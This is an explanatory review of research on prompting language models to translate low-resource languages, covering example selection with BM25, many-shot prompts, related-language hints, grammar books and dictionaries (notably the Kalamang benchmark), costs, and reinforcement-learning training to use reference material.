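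These gains are much larger than in the other two studies, probably in part because the sentences average fewer than six words, so an example that explains one word can clarify a large share of the input. The direction of translation also differs. These models had to understand Komi-Yazva but write Russian, which they already do well, so learning what a word meant was often enough. However, when Lu and colleagues translated into English, examples helped less than in the other direction. Their examples for translation into English were random, while Parshakov's shared word parts with the sentence to be translated.

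Some of the gain may also come from copying the linguist's style. The Russian translations all come from the same book, so a model can pick up the linguist's phrasing from the examples. Matching it would raise chrF even if the model interpreted Komi-Yazva no more accurately than before. Parshakov did not have speakers rate the translations, though scores from a judge model rose in a similar pattern.

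### Why the weakest model gained most

Weaker models don't consistently gain more from examples. In SMOL's results, the weakest model gained 4.2 points and the strongest gained nothing, but four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the newer results don't fit it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher average than GPT-4.1 in the ten-language test and still gained more. On Komi-Yazva, the strongest and weakest models gained the least, and models with middling to good scores gained the most.

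A better explanation is that an example helps when it supplies something the model lacks *and* the model has learned enough to use it. The same Tamazight sentence showed both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 that they should write in Tifinagh. Gemini gained 24.6 points from it and GPT-4.1 gained 14.2, presumably because Gemini had learned more Tamazight. Qwen3 30B seems to have learned so little Komi-Yazva, or any related language, that it can't interpret most of each sentence even with eight examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, may have learned from the larger Komi languages, or even from a scan of the 1961 book, in which case the examples would repeat much of what it had already learned.

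GPT-4o's average gain of 4.2 points in the SMOL test could come from large gains in a few of the 80 languages or, equally, from small gains in all of them. If ten examples had fixed the script in 13 or 14 languages, adding 25 points in each as in Tamazight, those languages alone would account for the entire average gain. The average doesn't show which of these happened, though the difference would matter a great deal to a speaker of any one language.

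Gemini 2.0 Pro's lack of improvement is more puzzling, because a score of 38.9 leaves plenty of room for improvement. Its remaining errors were probably in rare words, word endings and idioms that ten sentences seldom contain. The zero is also an average across languages, so gains in some may have cancelled losses in others. Examples can cause losses by misleading a model, for instance by prompting it to reuse a word in the wrong sense.

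### Adding a related language

If ten sentences contain too little of the language, a prompt might also include text in a related language that the model knows better. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Konkani, spoken in western India, and Tunisian Arabic. When translating an English sentence into Konkani, the model also received the sentence in Marathi, a larger neighbouring language, and an instruction to make only minor adjustments to the Marathi version. Each example in the prompt included all three languages. For Tunisian Arabic, the related language was Modern Standard Arabic.

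They used two small open models, Hermes 2 Pro with 8 billion parameters and TowerInstruct with 7 billion, and between zero and five examples chosen for similar meaning. For Konkani, the headline result is a rise from 29.6 to 30.3 chrF++ with Hermes. But this compares the best score without Marathi, which came with three examples, with the best score with Marathi, which came with one. Scores jumped around as examples were added, so picking the best of six settings partly rewards luck. Averaging their scores over one to five examples gives a steadier comparison:

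| Language and model | Examples only | Examples plus related language |
|---|---|---|
| Konkani, Hermes | 26.3 | 28.0 |
| Konkani, TowerInstruct | 20.1 | 10.7 |
| Tunisian Arabic, Hermes | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| Tunisian Arabic, TowerInstruct | 18.1 | 18.6 |

The related language helped slightly in two cases, hurt slightly in one and halved the score in another. None of the gains passed Ramasethu and colleagues' significance test, which repeatedly redraws the test sentences at random to see whether a difference persists. However, the differences listed for that test don't match the study's score tables. For Hermes with one example, the tables imply a gain of 6.7 points from adding Marathi, but the significance test lists a loss of 0.9. The size of the effect on Konkani is uncertain as a result.

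Adding the Marathi translation helped most when the prompt had no examples. Hermes scored 1.3 on Konkani from the English sentence alone and 24.9 with the Marathi added. A single Konkani example without the Marathi had almost the same effect, raising the score to 23.7. Konkani and Marathi share a script and many words, so either the translation or the example may have been enough to show the model roughly what kind of text to produce. The study doesn't report how the unchanged Marathi translation would score as Konkani, which would show how much of the 24.9 reflects knowledge of Konkani.

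The experiment was also easier than normal use because the Marathi and Arabic translations came from existing parallel data. A user with only an English sentence would have to produce the Marathi first, and any mistake in it could carry over into the Konkani. Choosing a related language that the model officially supports did not help. With Hindi in place of Marathi, Hermes scored 24.1 with one example and only 2.5 with five.

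The related language was more useful after fine-tuning with it. Ramasethu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on about 900 sentences, then compared prompts with and without the related translation again, but with no examples. Including the translation helped in all four cases, raising Hermes from 36.6 to 40.2 on Konkani and TowerInstruct from 17.4 to 31.9. The Marathi sentence therefore contained useful information that a handful of examples did not reliably get these small models to use.

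## Do hundreds or thousands of examples help more?

Hundreds of examples clearly help a model write a language with very little training data, but improve its understanding of the language much less. Even in writing, each doubling of the number of examples adds only about one chrF++ point. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work. It reported gains from hundreds or thousands of examples on several tasks, including translation into Bemba and Kurdish with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

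### From ten examples to a thousand

Lu and colleagues ran their ten-language experiment, published in April 2026, well past ten examples. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, with up to 1,000 examples and in both directions. The examples came from a pool of 1,012 FLORES+ sentences, and the models translated 997 other sentences from the same test set. These are the chrF++ scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash with randomly chosen examples:

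| Language | Into it, 10 examples | 100 | 1,000 | Gain from 10 to 1,000 | Into English, 10 examples | 1,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oro | 24.8 | 35.0 | 42.9 | +18.1 | 30.6 | 39.0 | +8.4 |
| Tamazight | 29.0 | 33.2 | 38.2 | +9.2 | 46.3 | 48.8 | +2.5 |
| Ladin | 45.5 | 49.3 | 53.9 | +8.4 | 63.9 | 64.0 | +0.1 |
| Ibibio | 27.3 | 31.9 | 34.5 | +7.2 | 39.1 | 42.0 | +2.9 |
| Emakhuwa | 28.9 | 33.0 | 36.0 | +7.1 | 46.3 | 47.4 | +1.1 |
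| Anaang | 24.3 | 26.9 | 29.0 | +4.7 | 34.9 | 38.4 | +3.5 |
| Quechua | 35.2 | 36.7 | 38.8 | +3.6 | 43.0 | 43.7 | +0.7 |
| Efik | 32.2 | 34.4 | 35.6 | +3.4 | 36.5 | 37.7 | +1.2 |
| Mauritian Creole | 58.7 | 59.8 | 60.8 | +2.1 | 71.6 | 71.5 | −0.1 |
| Sudanese Arabic | 45.5 | 46.1 | 47.5 | +2.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | +0.2 |
| *Average* | 35.1 | 38.6 | 41.7 | +6.6 | 47.7 | 49.8 | +2.1 |

For most of these languages, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised scores more than the first ten examples did. In the nine languages where GPT-4.1 could handle 500-example prompts, going from 10 to 500 examples raised its score by 5.6 points on average, similar to Gemini's gain of 5.8.

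The scores for translation into English, which can be compared across languages, are less encouraging. Without examples, Gemini scored 34.5 from Efik and 70.8 from Mauritian Creole, probably because of the creole's French vocabulary. With 1,000 examples, the scores rose to 37.7 and 71.5, which narrowed the gap from 36 points to 34.

A likely reason the two directions differ is that a thousand sentences repeat some parts of the language often and others hardly at all. At 20 words each, the sentences total about 20,000 words. Common endings, spellings and function words appear many times in a text of that size, which helps a model write them. Most rarer nouns and verbs appear once or never, and those are probably most of what a model lacks when translating into English.

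### One point per doubling

Lu and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly log-linear, meaning that equal *ratios* of examples add equal numbers of points. If so, the gain per tenfold increase should be constant:

gain per tenfold increase = (later score − earlier score) / log₁₀(later count / earlier count)

Gemini's average score was 34.4 with 5 examples, 37.5 with 50, 40.2 with 250 and 41.7 with 1,000.

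| Examples | Points gained | Tenfold steps | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 50 | 3.1 | 1.00 | 3.1 |
| 50 to 250 | 2.7 | 0.70 | 3.9 |
| 250 to 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 2.5 |

The description fits the scores fairly well. A straight line between the first and last scores would rise by 3.2 points per tenfold increase in examples, or just under one point per doubling. It would predict 37.6 at 50 examples and 39.8 at 250, both within half a point of the real scores. But gains were slowest in the last interval, mostly because of its second half. Going from 250 to 500 examples added about 1 point, and going from 500 to 1,000 added 0.6. That could be the start of a plateau or just noise. If the line continued, 10,000 examples would bring the average to about 45.

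Even when scores rise in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, each added sentence helps less than the one before. Increasing a prompt from 5 examples to 50 takes 45 sentences and adds twice as many points as increasing it from 250 to 1,000, which takes 750. For a community that has to pay a translator, the first 50 sentences bring by far the most improvement for the money.

### Oro and Sudanese Arabic

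The average curve describes few of the languages well. Oro alone accounts for more than a quarter of the total gain between 10 and 1,000 examples. Its chrF++ score rose at every step, from 13.6 without examples to 31.6 with 50 and 39.3 with 250. The native speaker who gave the 10-shot translation of the oil leak sentence 0 out of 100 gave the 250-shot translation 60. For that sentence, at least, the translation conveyed the meaning better as Oro's chrF++ score rose.

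Sudanese Arabic hardly moved. It scored 43.9 without examples, 46.4 with 50, 46.1 with 100 and 47.5 with 1,000.

Lu and colleagues suggest, but did not test directly, that results for Oro kept improving because further examples supplied words, spelling and sentence structure that Gemini lacked. Gemini can already write Arabic, and much of the difference between its output and the Sudanese reference may be a choice between acceptable wordings, which no number of examples would settle.

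### Why fifty well-chosen examples can match 250 random ones

A longer prompt is more likely to contain the words that a particular sentence needs. Searching the pool for those words does the same job with fewer examples. Lu and colleagues searched with BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. For each candidate example, it adds up a score over the words that the candidate shares with the input:

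score = Σ IDF(w) × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L̄))

IDF(w) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of sentences in the pool, and n is the number that contain the word w, so rare words get a high IDF. The count of w in the candidate, f, appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a second occurrence adds less than the first. L is the candidate's length and L̄ is the average length. Comparing the two keeps long sentences from scoring higher merely because they contain more words. The constants k₁ and b, typically about 1.5 and 0.75, set the strength of these two corrections.

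Suppose "oil" appears in 4 of the 1,012 sentences and "was" in 250. Their IDF values are 5.4 and 1.1. In a candidate of average length, with k₁ at 1.5, a word that occurs once scores 0.4 times its IDF, which is 2.2 for "oil" and 0.4 for "was". Sharing "oil" adds more to the candidate's score than sharing four words as common as "was".

This is where random selection wastes space. A random set of 50 sentences has only an 18% chance of including any of the four that mention oil. With 250 sentences the chance is 68%. BM25 would rank all four near the top every time. Lu and colleagues searched only the English side of the pool, so they used the method only for translation out of English. These are Gemini's averages over the ten languages:

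| Examples | Random | BM25 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 | +2.4 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 | +2.7 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 | +1.1 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 | +0.1 |

Fifty retrieved examples did at least as well as 250 random ones, and did better with GPT-4.1 (by about 0.9 points) and Gemma 3 (by about 1.5 points). The advantage was largest for Oro, at 7.2 points with 50 examples, and only about half a point for Sudanese Arabic and Mauritian Creole.

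The advantage had to disappear at 1,000 because the pool contains only 1,012 sentences. Each method leaves out 12, so the two prompts share at least 988 examples. The last row of the table therefore can't show whether retrieval would still help with a larger pool.

GPT-4.1's scores with randomly selected examples are poor evidence that it keeps improving up to 1,000 examples. The scores jump between 500 and 1,000 examples for the same four languages (Sudanese Arabic, Mauritian Creole, Ladin and Emakhuwa) in both translation directions. For Sudanese Arabic, GPT-4.1 scored 48.9 with 1,000 random examples and 46.3 with 1,000 retrieved ones, although the prompts contained almost exactly the same sentences. An unreported difference between the runs seems a more likely cause of the jumps than the extra examples.

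In classification, retrieval can lose most of its lead over random selection as more examples are added to the prompt, even when the pool is large. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested small open models on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, with about 10,000 examples to choose from. BM25 retrieval beat random selection by 51.5 percentage points with one example and by 4.9 with 1,500. But 1,500 random examples include about 19 for each category, which covers nearly everything the task requires. Translation has no short list of answers, and a sentence can always contain a word that the random examples lack, so retrieval may well keep more of its value there.

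Other refinements made little difference. Lu and colleagues also tried a neural search model that compares meanings, and it did slightly worse than BM25 in most cases. That makes sense if the prompt works partly as a word list, since an example that contains the word "oil" helps more in translating it than one about petroleum. Putting the most similar example first or last, or sorting examples by length, rarely changed a score by more than half a point. The ordering tests used at most 25 examples, so they are weak evidence about the effect of position in a prompt with hundreds.

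### When the only examples are Bible verses

These experiments give the model an advantage that most users would not have. Salim, Carlin and colleagues point out in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) that studies usually take the examples and the test sentences from the same source, which is unrealistic for a language with hardly any data. The FLORES+ examples share a subject range, style and spelling standard with the sentences to be translated, whereas for most of the world's languages the only sizeable translated text is the Bible.

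Lu and colleagues repeated the test with Bible verses in six of the languages. They again chose examples with BM25, and the model still had to translate FLORES+ sentences from English. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Language | No examples | 10 verses | 1,000 verses | 1,000 FLORES+ sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efik | 31.3 | 33.8 | 35.4 | 35.9 |
| Ibibio | 25.0 | 29.0 | 33.1 | 34.4 |
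| Emakhuwa | 26.8 | 29.0 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mauritian Creole | 55.4 | 56.9 | 57.0 | 61.1 |
| Oro | 13.6 | 20.7 | 25.3 | 43.2 |
| Quechua | 33.4 | 32.9 | 32.5 | 38.8 |

In Efik, Bible verses produced about 90% of the gain. In Oro, they produced only 40%, and a thousand verses helped less than five retrieved FLORES+ sentences, which gave a score of 28.6. In Quechua, translations were worse with the verses than with no examples.

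Part of the shortfall must come from vocabulary, because words like "valve", "barrel" and "squadron leader" rarely appear in scripture. Vocabulary can't explain why Efik did so well and Quechua so badly, since the verses cover the same topics in both. A Bible may also use a different dialect or spelling from the test set, in which case the model would learn forms that the reference doesn't use. This is a plausible explanation for Quechua's result, because the language has many regional varieties. Lu and colleagues conclude only that the usefulness of religious text depends on how close it is to the target text in each language.

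### Where longer prompts stop helping

Gemini 2.5 Flash completed every run. The open models often failed at 500 or 1,000 examples, either because the prompt exceeded the context window (the model's limit on tokens) or because the output got worse. Llama 3.3 70B's score for Ibibio rose from 18.9 without examples to 27.7 with 250 retrieved examples, then dropped to 20.4 with 1,000. Tamazight caused problems with fewer examples because its script takes up so many tokens. Llama's score reached 22.8 with 50 retrieved examples and fell to 10.4 with 250. 500 Tamazight examples exceeded even GPT-4.1's context window.

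Some of Gemini's curves also peak early, mostly in translation into English. Its best scores from Ladin (64.7) and Sudanese Arabic (65.7) both came with 50 examples. With 1,000, it scored 64.0 from Ladin and 65.2 from Sudanese Arabic. Differences this small look more like a plateau than harm from the extra examples.

Salim and colleagues used much longer prompts, up to about a million tokens. They tested two open models built for long inputs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron UltraLong, on Javanese and Sundanese, two widely spoken languages of Indonesia. Scores rose by about 4 chrF++ points on average, with most of the gain reached by somewhere between 16,000 and 65,000 tokens. If a pair of sentences takes 80 tokens, that is roughly 200 to 800 examples, a range in which Gemini was still improving.

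Beyond that, scores stayed flat, then fell in the last half of the context window, sometimes below the zero-shot score. Qwen's answers also became much longer near the limit, a sign that it was no longer simply translating the sentence. Salim and colleagues think the model's attention may spread too thinly over so many examples. Both models are small, so larger ones may do better.

Adding ordinary Javanese web text to the prompt, with no translations, raised Qwen's score for translation into Javanese by only 0.2 points, while adding parallel sentences raised it by 2.7. A set of instructions and answers written entirely in Javanese helped nearly as much as parallel sentences for translation into English, but added only 0.5 points for translation into Javanese. Google Translate had produced that set from English, so a similar set would be hard to make for a language without a working translator.

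### What long prompts cost

Lu and colleagues put the cost of translating their 997 test sentences with 250 examples at $2 to $3 per language, but up to $12 for Tamazight in Tifinagh script. These prices are for Gemini 2.5 Flash at a discounted rate for work that can wait. GPT-4.1 cost about $46 for Efik at its standard rate, or nearly five cents per sentence.

That is affordable for a few documents, but the whole research project, including pilot runs, used more than $30,000 in API credits, which are prepaid charges for running commercial models. About three quarters of that went on prompts with 500 or more examples. On Gemini, going from 250 examples to 1,000 added 1.5 points with random selection and 0.6 with BM25.

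Retrieval shortens the prompt but makes it different for every sentence. Bertsch and colleagues note that with a single random set of examples, the model can process the set once, store the result and reuse it for every input. Whether 50 newly retrieved examples cost less than 250 stored ones depends on how much a provider discounts stored text. Fine-tuning avoids the recurring charge for examples, although Gemma 3 did about as well with 25 retrieved examples as it did after fine-tuning on the whole pool.

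### Searching a larger collection

What happens when the pool is much bigger than 1,012 sentences? Alastruey and colleagues built a retrieval system on top of all the parallel text they had collected. It works as follows:

1. It cuts the input into sentences and short runs of words, usually 5 to 30 pieces in all.
2. For each piece, it finds up to 64 examples with BM25 and up to 64 more by similarity of meaning.
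3. It removes duplicates and ranks the rest by similarity and by the estimated quality of the translation.
4. It selects up to 80 examples that together cover as many of the input's words as possible. Adding more than 80 brought negligible improvement.

If a language pair has few or no translations, the system looks for untranslated sentences in the target language that seem to mean the same as the input. It then treats them as translations.

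The researchers tested this on 56 translation directions from BOUQuET with three models: two versions of Llama 3 and OMT-LLaMA, their own translation model. They divided the directions by the number of sentence pairs available to search. The table shows chrF++ for single sentences before and after retrieval:

| Model | Under 30,000 pairs (25 directions) | 30,000 pairs or more (31 directions) |
|---|---|---|
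| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 → 23.3 (+1.6) | 24.3 → 28.2 (+3.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.7 → 28.5 (+0.8) | 32.7 → 36.2 (+3.5) |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 31.0 → 31.6 (+0.5) | 39.8 → 42.1 (+2.3) |

Retrieval helped every model, but least where data were scarcest. Gains on whole paragraphs were smaller, at 0.6 to 0.8 points with the smaller collections and 0.9 to 2.3 points with the larger ones. This is probably because most stored examples are single sentences or words.

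The two columns cover different languages, which weakens the comparison. Directions with more parallel text also started from higher scores, so the models may have been better at using the retrieved examples. Shrinking the collection for one language and repeating the test would separate the effect of collection size from that of the models' starting ability. It is also unclear how much of the improvement a reader would notice. Scores on MetricX, a learned metric that predicts human ratings, improved clearly in the directions with more data, but scores on xCOMET, another learned metric, changed by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

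These results can be reconciled with Lu and colleagues', in which Oro started with one of the lowest scores and gained the most from retrieval. Lu and colleagues gave every language the same number of sentences to search, and under that condition a language that the model knows poorly has more to gain. Alastruey and colleagues used whatever text existed, and such a language usually has little. Oro had 1,012 translated sentences only because a recent project on the languages of Nigeria's Ibom region had produced them.

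## Can a grammar book and a dictionary replace example sentences?

A grammar book and a dictionary can only partly replace example sentences. For a language that a model hardly knows, a dictionary can help about as much as example sentences do, and the two work best together. A grammar book's explanations usually add little to either.

More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, according to *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024), but most have far too few translated sentences to train a translation model.

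### The Kalamang benchmark

Kalamang, a Papuan language of eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it to build a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. A model must translate short sentences between Kalamang and English using a word list, 375 sentence pairs and a 500-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser.

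Tanzer took the test too. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the sentences over several weeks with access to the sentence pairs and the internet. His translations into Kalamang scored 57.0 chrF. A language model that could fit only parts of the book in its prompt scored 45.8, according to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole grammar in its prompt, scored 59.1. Google concluded that the model learned to translate "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content", as quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*.

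Those models are now outdated. The most recent score found in a search for a large commercial model is from August 2025, when Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1 and got 58.2. Researchers still use the benchmark, though sometimes for other purposes. For example, *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test how well small models work from a compressed copy of a long document.

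Matching Tanzer is also less impressive than it sounds, because he was a beginner. Aycock and colleagues add that he may have learned some Kalamang from the test sentences. Google had Tanzer, who was not fluent, rate both Gemini's translations and his own.

### Splitting the book

Visser's grammar explains Kalamang in prose and illustrates the explanations with more than a thousand translated sentences. A prompt that contains the whole book is therefore also a many-shot prompt, and the high scores could come from the sentences alone. To find out, Aycock and colleagues separated the translated examples from the explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper relative of the model Google had tested. These are the chrF++ scores on 100 test sentences:

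| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five retrieved sentences for each word of the input | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| The book's sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

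Grammar explanations make up about four fifths of the book, yet removing them did not make translation into English worse. The explanations alone led to worse translations than a plain word list. The retrieved example sentences worked better than the whole book for translation into Kalamang, with a prompt less than 1% as long.

This weakens the idea that Gemini learned Kalamang from its grammar. Google's experiment showed that a model could translate with the book in its prompt, but not which part of the book it was using. If the model had learned from Visser's explanations how Kalamang marks the object of a verb, for example, deleting them should have made its translations into English worse. A simpler account is that it matched words and patterns against translated sentences, as it would with any prompt full of examples.

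The results for translation *into* Kalamang are less clear. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher than its examples alone, and the lead was still 3.0 points when both prompts also included the word list and 400 more sentences. Aycock and colleagues attribute the lead to vocabulary. The explanations mention many Kalamang words in passing, so the whole book covers more of the words in the test. Across all the prompts, scores rose almost linearly with the share of test words covered. Vocabulary is therefore enough to explain the lead, although a correlation across a small set of prompts can't rule out some contribution from the grammar rules.

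Most of the lead also disappeared when the sentences came with glosses, the word-by-word annotations that linguists write under an example. In the Kalamang phrase *sor=at*, the gloss identifies *sor* as "fish" and *=at* as an object marker. With glossed sentences, the model scored 33.7 when translating into Kalamang, only 0.7 points lower than with the whole book. Glosses contain grammatical information, so the model may have been able to use some grammar when it was attached to a particular word.

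The book did not help in two larger languages, Nepali and Guarani. None of the prompts changed Gemini's Nepali scores by a full point. In Guarani, the whole book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2, and the explanations alone lowered it to 19.3.

Aycock and colleagues did find that grammar seemed more useful for some tasks, such as writing glosses for new Kalamang sentences and telling a real sentence from a copy with its words out of order. For both, they replaced the book's prose with a list of features, such as word order and case marking, from the Grambank database. The list was not much shorter than the prose. Gemini labelled 46.1% of word parts correctly with the list and the book's examples, 45.4% with the examples alone, and 40.1% with the whole book. In the word-order task, the list added up to three percentage points. These gains are small, and the glossing test had only 97 sentences.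 The examples alone beat the whole book by 5.3 points in glossing, so most of the improvement over the book came from leaving out the prose.

### A newer model and native readers

Adding the grammar to the parallel sentences did not help GPT-4.1 much. In Shaw and colleagues' test, it scored 17.4 chrF on Kalamang with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. The last two scores differ by 1.5 points, and each has a standard deviation of about 3.

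The same researchers then tested GPT-4.1 on Kanuri, which has nearly ten million speakers, most of them around Lake Chad. They scanned a 373-page grammar from 1981 that had never been digitised, so the model's pretraining data is unlikely to have included it. The model received a dictionary and either the full grammar or just the 2,001 example sentences from it. A linguist who knew no Kanuri did the same task with the dictionary and the grammar.

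The test sentences were longer and harder than the Kalamang ones, and the gains were far smaller. GPT-4.1 scored 13.6 with no material, 17.7 with the full grammar and 19.2 with the example sentences. The linguist scored 19.3. Shaw and colleagues had expected the grammar to be more useful on an unfamiliar subject, so they also tested sentences about humanitarian aid. On those, the score was 23.4 with the full grammar and 24.3 with the example sentences.

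Kanuri speakers translated the results back into English to check the meaning. A reader then compared each back-translation with that of a native speaker's version, without knowing which was which. If the two were equally good, the reader would prefer the native speaker's only half the time. On the first set of sentences, the reader preferred GPT-4.1's version about 14% of the time when the model had the example sentences and 10% when it had the full grammar, and preferred the linguist's version about 13% of the time. These shares are too close to rank, but all are far below 50%. In one failure, advice to stay away from a person shouting in public came back as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

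The linguist, though trained to read grammars, could not produce good Kanuri from one either, which suggests that the limit comes partly from the books.

### What did the model already know?

A high score with a grammar in the prompt doesn't show that the model learned anything from it. In *Back to School*, Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo example sentences and a full grammar for each of 16 languages, and dictionary entries for the ten that had a usable dictionary. With all this material, the model scored 68.4 chrF++ when translating into English from Kabuverdianu, a Portuguese-based creole spoken in Cape Verde. It scored 69.3 with no material at all, presumably because it knew Portuguese and had seen some Kabuverdianu. The same kind of prompt did help when translating from Kalamang, raising the score from 11.3 to 34.8, although that final score was only about half the one for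 Kabuverdianu.

A zero-shot baseline is therefore essential, but a low score doesn't prove that the model had no training data in the language. As the Tamazight results showed, a single example can bring out what a model learned in training, and a grammar book could do the same. Visser's grammar is free to download, so it may be in the training data of models from the past few years. GPT-4.1's zero-shot score of 17.4 suggests that it learned little Kalamang in training, though it may have learned some.

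Disguising the language is a stricter control. *Rashid* (2026) applies a cipher to real languages so that a model can't recall what it knows of them. Its prompts add word meanings, examples and grammatical descriptions step by step. Comparing a baseline that contains only the disguised sentence with one that uses the original language and no help shows how much of a model's normal score depends on prior exposure to the language.

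### What dictionary entries add

In dictionary prompting, a program looks up each word of the input and puts the closest entries in the prompt. The lookup is harder than it sounds, because sentences contain inflected words while dictionaries list base forms. LingoLLM, a system described by Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2024) in *Hire a Linguist!*, deals with this in four steps:

1. A morphological analyser, a program that linguists write for the particular language, splits each word into a stem and grammatical markers.
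2. The system looks up each stem in a dictionary. If it finds no exact match, it takes the entry with the closest spelling.
3. It writes out the sentence as a string of meanings and markers, and adds the grammar book or a summary of it.
4. The language model turns all this into a normal sentence.

The markers can determine who did what. Given only the stems of a sentence in Gitksan, a language of western Canada, the system translated it as "Did the moose shoot the grouse?" With the markers included, one of which showed that the subject was "you", it produced "What did you shoot over there, a grouse or a moose?", which is nearly right.

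Zhang and colleagues tested LingoLLM with a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on ten translation directions in eight languages. The average BLEU score was 0.5 with no help, 3.2 with three random examples, 8.2 with the dictionary and 10.5 with the full system, so the dictionary accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. The system also raised GPT-4's accuracy on 20 maths problems in Manchu from 19% to 75%. Unlike BLEU, this measure doesn't depend on how closely the wording matches a reference translation.

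Three random examples are a weak alternative, so the experiment doesn't show that a dictionary beats a good set of sentences. In Wolof, they even beat the full system by 13.5 to 8.1. GPT-4 also left much of the material unused. One of the researchers, who knew no Manchu, spent two hours translating 35 sentences into English with the same resources and scored 20.3, while LingoLLM scored 9.1. That human advantage is much bigger than in Kanuri, perhaps because GPT-4 was an older model or because a person with a dictionary can read a language more easily than write it.

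Dictionary entries can also lower translation quality. In Hus and Anastasopoulos's study, adding only dictionary entries to the prompt improved translation into two of the ten languages with a usable dictionary, Kalamang (from 5.1 to 27.1) and Chuvash (from 2.6 to 13.7), but lowered the score in the other eight. In Minangkabau, spoken by millions of people in Indonesia, the score fell from 42.0 to 28.1. GPT-4 Turbo could already produce some Minangkabau, and the entries probably led it to replace good words with base forms or wrong senses. Adding example sentences to the entries reversed most of the losses, perhaps because the sentences show words in use, and raised the Minangkabau score to 47.0.

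*Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of Manchu, also found dictionaries more useful than grammar. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding no noticeable benefit from either grammar or step-by-step reasoning.

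### Can models follow written rules at all?

Hus and Anastasopoulos provide the best case for including the grammar book. These are GPT-4 Turbo's average chrF++ scores over all 16 languages, six of which had no dictionary entries in the prompt:

| Material in the prompt | Into the language | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 34.1 |
| Dictionary entries and sentences | 30.3 | 35.7 |
| Dictionary entries, sentences and grammar | 26.7 | 37.5 |

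Adding the grammar made translation into the languages worse and translation into English slightly better. Two languages, Natugu and Kalamang, account for almost three quarters of the improvement in translation into English. Both are nearly absent from the web, and Hus and Anastasopoulos suggest that grammars are most useful for languages with fewer than 1,000 parallel sentences. But their prompts included each whole book, with its translated examples. The gain in Natugu, from 9.9 to 23.7, could come from those examples as easily as from the rules.

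*Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) tests the rules separately by using constructed languages, which a model can't have seen in pretraining. According to a summary by Šnajdr and colleagues, models had some measurable ability to learn from grammatical descriptions. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning greatly improved this ability, but complex grammar remained difficult.

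*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) replaces the prose with formal rules that map one artificial language onto another. Current models can translate by following such rules, though they do worse with large grammars, long sentences and unfamiliar scripts. The Kalamang results therefore don't establish that models can't use grammar. A reference grammar is hundreds of pages long and describes the language for other linguists. To translate one sentence with it, a model has to find the few rules that apply, work out how they interact and choose the right words.

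### Training a model to use reference material

If using a dictionary and a grammar is a skill, perhaps a model can practise it on some languages and apply it to others. Šnajdr and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each prompt contained:

- a short profile of the language
- the sentence to translate and the direction of translation
- two dictionary entries for each word of the sentence
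- three or five parallel sentences
- two passages from a grammar book, where one was available
- an instruction to reason step by step before giving the translation.

A program chose the dictionary entries, sentences and passages that shared the most letters, in the same order, with the input. The training data were about 23,600 sentence pairs from four varieties of Romansh, which is spoken in Switzerland, and from seven languages with published grammars. An AI model had generated many of the dictionary entries because most of those seven languages had no adequate dictionary.

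The researchers trained the models with group-relative reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. A program calculates the chrF of each final translation, ignores the reasoning before it, and gives zero if it can't find a translation. It then compares each answer with the others in the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers score 20, 30, 30 and 40. The average is 30 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst one less likely, within limits that keep the model close to its original state. The model gets no instructions on how to use the dictionary, but answers that use it well tend to score higher.

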